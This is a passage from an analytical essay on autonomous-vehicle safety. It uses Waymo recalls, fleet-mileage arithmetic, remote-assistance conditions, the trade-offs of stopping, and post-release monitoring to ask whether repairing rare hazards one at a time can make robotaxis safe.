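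Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) adds that the agency had asked for comments on new guidance covering emergency workers and remote assistance. A bill in Congress would require emergency hotlines and a way to keep vehicles out of designated areas. The same package of announcements allowed Zoox, another robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

A binding US vehicle standard must use objective terms and test procedures. Regulators can write such tests for a stopped school bus or a row of flares, but it is hard to write one for a scene that nobody has described. A standard could therefore make developers fix the situations in the letter and still leave much of the tail untested.

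### Do these cases show a ceiling?

| Situation | Rare on the road? | Missing from the data? | Known and still mishandled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus with its stop arm out | No | Probably not, because vehicles reacted to the buses | Yes, after a software fix |
| Flooded road | Uncommon, but expected in heavy rain | Unclear, although the vehicle detected the water | Yes |
| Motorway roadworks | No | Not as a category | Yes, after a software fix |
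| Police officer directing traffic | Uncommon for one driver, routine for a fleet | Not as a category | Yes |
| Emergency scene | Uncommon for one driver, routine for a fleet | Unclear, and it may differ between companies | Yes |
| City-wide power cut | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

Most of these failures involve a small number of situations that anyone could have named, and the same kinds of error recurred, so they don't look like domain B. With so few types, drive/fail/fix should work well, but several repairs did not last. The immediate problem seems to be the quality of the repairs, which Koopman took for granted in the 2018 calculation.

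The tail may still be long. Repeated errors are much more likely to lead to complaints, investigations and recalls than the hazards in B, each of which would usually happen once, look unlike the others and attract little attention. A named situation can also have its own tail. "Motorway roadworks" covers many arrangements of cones, signs, lorries and temporary markings, so Waymo's June update may have fixed the layouts its vehicles had encountered in April and May but not the ones in Burlingame. If so, a single recall category contains many of B's types.

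### More vehicles, more surprises

The expected number of encounters with a hazard is its rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a year will encounter a once-in-100-million-mile event about once in 20 years. Waymo, at about 200 million miles a year, will encounter it about twice a year, and a fleet ten times larger about 20 times a year. Drawing on Koopman's argument, Squair (2018) similarly concluded in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that rare events become visible when a company moves from testing to production.

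The number of incidents can therefore grow even as the vehicle gets safer, if mileage rises faster than repairs lower the hazard rate. In domain B, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would meet about 2,000 hazards, nearly all of new types. Even if engineers repaired every one, about 38 a week, they would reduce the hazard rate by only 2% in a year. Waymo's recalls covered 18% more vehicles in November 2026 than in the flood recall in May. If mileage grew by that much in a year, the total number of hazards would rise by about 16% despite the repairs.

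Vehicles that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 vehicles pass each motorway closure, and on average one of them drives into it. If the vehicles failed independently, the chance of seven or more failing at the same closure would be about one in 14,000. But if one closure in 100 has a layout that the software always misreads, all 100 vehicles fail there and none fail at the other 99 closures, although the average is still one per closure.

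The seven vehicles in the Bay Area on 18 May look more like the second pattern. In that pattern, a fleet's mileage can exaggerate the strength of the evidence, as repeated frames of one pedestrian do in a test set. For example, 100 vehicles that safely pass the same closure in one night test the software on only one layout.

An advantage of shared software is that a repair can reach every vehicle at once. Waymo applied its first flood restrictions to the whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio incident, which nobody could do with thousands of human drivers. A faulty update can spread just as quickly, so a cautious developer would try each update on a few vehicles first.

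Testing an update on a small part of the fleet finds common faults but few rare ones. If 5% of Waymo's fleet used a new version for a week, it would drive about 190,000 miles. A week without a fault would show with 95% confidence only that faults occur less than once per 63,000 miles. A fault that appears once per 10 million miles would almost certainly go unnoticed until the whole fleet had the update.

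### When the vehicle needs help

A vehicle can also reduce the risk from unfamiliar situations it can't identify. When it detects uncertainty, it slows down or stops, and if the uncertainty remains, it contacts a person who can see its camera images. Koopman describes current robotaxi services as hybrids of computer and human drivers, because remote assistants handle cases the computer can't. He argues that, except in very restricted conditions, the technology isn't viable for general use without them.

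He gives four conditions for this to be safe:

1. The vehicle must know when to ask. A network can be very confident about an unfamiliar input, and then no call takes place.
2. The assistant must understand the situation. That may mean reviewing earlier video to find out whether a pedestrian has fallen under the vehicle, or whether it passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds, and a company may forbid assistants to move vehicles remotely.
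4. Assistants must rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the vehicle often cannot catch them. If it asks whether a traffic light is red and the assistant wrongly answers that it is green, the vehicle has no better information with which to disagree.

The conditions have to hold together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle recognises 80% of unfamiliar hazards, the assistant understands 95% of those, there is enough time in 70%, and the assistant gives the right instruction in 98%. The whole chain then works in

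0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.52,

or about half of all cases. In domain B, that would halve the rate of unresolved hazards, as much as 50,000 repairs and 7 billion miles of driving would achieve. Even an imperfect fallback can therefore be far more useful than repairing rare hazards one at a time. But if the vehicle recognised only 10% of the hazards, even perfect assistants could resolve no more than 10%.

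A remote assistant can help a stationary vehicle find its way past a fire engine, but usually can't understand a scene quickly enough to prevent an imminent collision, so the vehicle has to make itself safe.

In his NASA talk, Koopman proposed giving part of that task to a "doer/checker" pair. The doer, which may use machine learning, plans the vehicle's movements. The checker is simpler, conventional software that engineers can verify thoroughly, and it intervenes if the plan would leave a defined safe region. This works well for speed limits and distances to detected obstacles. It doesn't solve the perception problem, because a checker that relies on the same list of objects as the doer can't protect a pedestrian missing from that list.

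The vehicle in San Antonio detected the water and drove on anyway, so a wrong rule for floods explains the incident more directly than a failure to detect unfamiliar inputs. Better detection would not have changed that rule. Koopman holds that every incident in the news is, in a real sense, a failure of one of his four conditions, but counting this one under the first stretches that condition quite far.

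He also complains that the industry is not giving "straight talk" about what handling edge cases takes. Calls per mile would not be enough to judge remote assistance, because a vehicle that never detects when it needs help makes very few calls. A regulator would also need to know how often vehicles failed to call when they should have, how long they waited for an answer, and how often the answer was wrong. Companies could estimate the missed calls by having people review a random sample of drives.

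Assistants face the most pressure when many vehicles need help at once. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles, each of which needs a minute of help once an hour. On average, about 17 assistants are busy, so a staff of 25 can usually cope. If a power cut makes all 1,000 vehicles call at once, the same 25 assistants need 40 minutes to help them all, and half the vehicles wait longer than 20 minutes. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, including those from hurricanes and earthquakes.

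### The cost of stopping

A stationary vehicle may block an ambulance, be hit from behind or leave its passenger in danger, even though stopping often seems safe. During the San Francisco floods in November 2026, one Waymo blocked a flooded junction, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget reported that another stopped in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside.

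Pulling over doesn't always help. A passenger in Atlanta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety at a flooded church.

In principle, the vehicle should stop if

q · H > C,

where q is the probability that continuing leads to an accident, H is the harm from that accident, and C is the expected harm from stopping. If H is 1,000 units and C is 1 unit on a quiet street, the vehicle should stop when q is above 0.1%. If stopping in a motorway lane costs 50 units, the threshold rises to 5%. The vehicle can estimate neither side well in an unfamiliar situation, and C can change quickly. An ambulance may arrive a minute after the vehicle has stopped in an empty street.

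The school-bus case may involve such a conflict. In its recall report, Waymo mentions features that keep its vehicles from impeding "priority vehicles". Moving out of the way is right when a fire engine needs to pass but dangerous beside a school bus letting children off. A repair that makes the vehicle move more readily for fire engines could therefore make it less safe around school buses.

A company can also stop the whole service. Waymo did this in several cities during storms, and it withdrew from motorways in all its markets after California's ban. This reduces exposure to many related hazards at once, including ones nobody has identified, but it deprives passengers of a means of transport. It works best when the company can predict the danger, as with a forecast storm, and offers little protection from a sudden flood or power cut.

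### Evidence from the field

ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release, which should reveal hazardous scenarios that were unknown during development. The manufacturer has to respond if the risk is higher than it estimated. In practice, someone has to detect an event, work out its cause, judge the risk, and decide whether vehicles can keep driving while engineers work on a repair. The manufacturer then has to check whether the repair worked.

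NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from mid-June to the end of 2025. Its contact with companies about such reports helped prompt seven recalls by July 2026. But crash reports can miss failures such as passing a school bus or delaying an ambulance, which may not cause a crash.

Manufacturers can look for other signs, such as hard braking, calls to remote assistants, disagreements between sensors, and objects that don't match the map. These signs can all be absent when a network misreads a scene with high confidence. Reports from outside the company can fill some of the gaps. The Austin school district, for example, compiled its own list of violations without relying on Waymo's software to detect them.

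The record should separate new types of hazard from repeats of types that engineers have already addressed. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and finds 400 new types in the first year, 100 in the second and 25 in the third. In the third year, it encounters one new type per 8 million miles. If one encounter in 1,000 with a new type is fatal, as in an earlier example, new types cause about one fatal crash per 8 billion miles. This would be good evidence that hazard types not yet found contribute little to the risk.

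In domain B, the same fleet would find about 1,980 new types in the first year, 1,940 in the second and 1,900 in the third. This nearly flat curve would show that the developer had reached Koopman's ceiling. Intermediate cases are harder to judge. If types follow Zipf's law with β = 1.25, the rate of new types per mile keeps falling, but only by 13% each time total mileage doubles, which is far too slow for repairs to remove most of the tail.

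A falling curve, like a Good-Turing estimate, is convincing only if the domain and the way of counting types stay the same. If the company moves into new cities or onto motorways, the rate should rise, but combining the new areas with millions of miles from familiar ones may hide the rise. The rate can also fall because reviewers become less attentive, so they need to check a random sample of drives to the same standard each year.

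The curve for repeated hazards deserves at least as much attention, because Waymo could have found no new type of situation in 2026 and still had serious problems with school buses and roadworks. A manufacturer can check a fix for a common hazard quickly. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles mishandle fewer than one school-bus stop in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 independent stops without an error, which a large fleet could collect during term time. For a hazard that occurs once per 10 billion miles, the same check would take 30 trillion miles, so the manufacturer has to rely on simulation, a test track or evidence that the fix works for a whole class of similar hazards.
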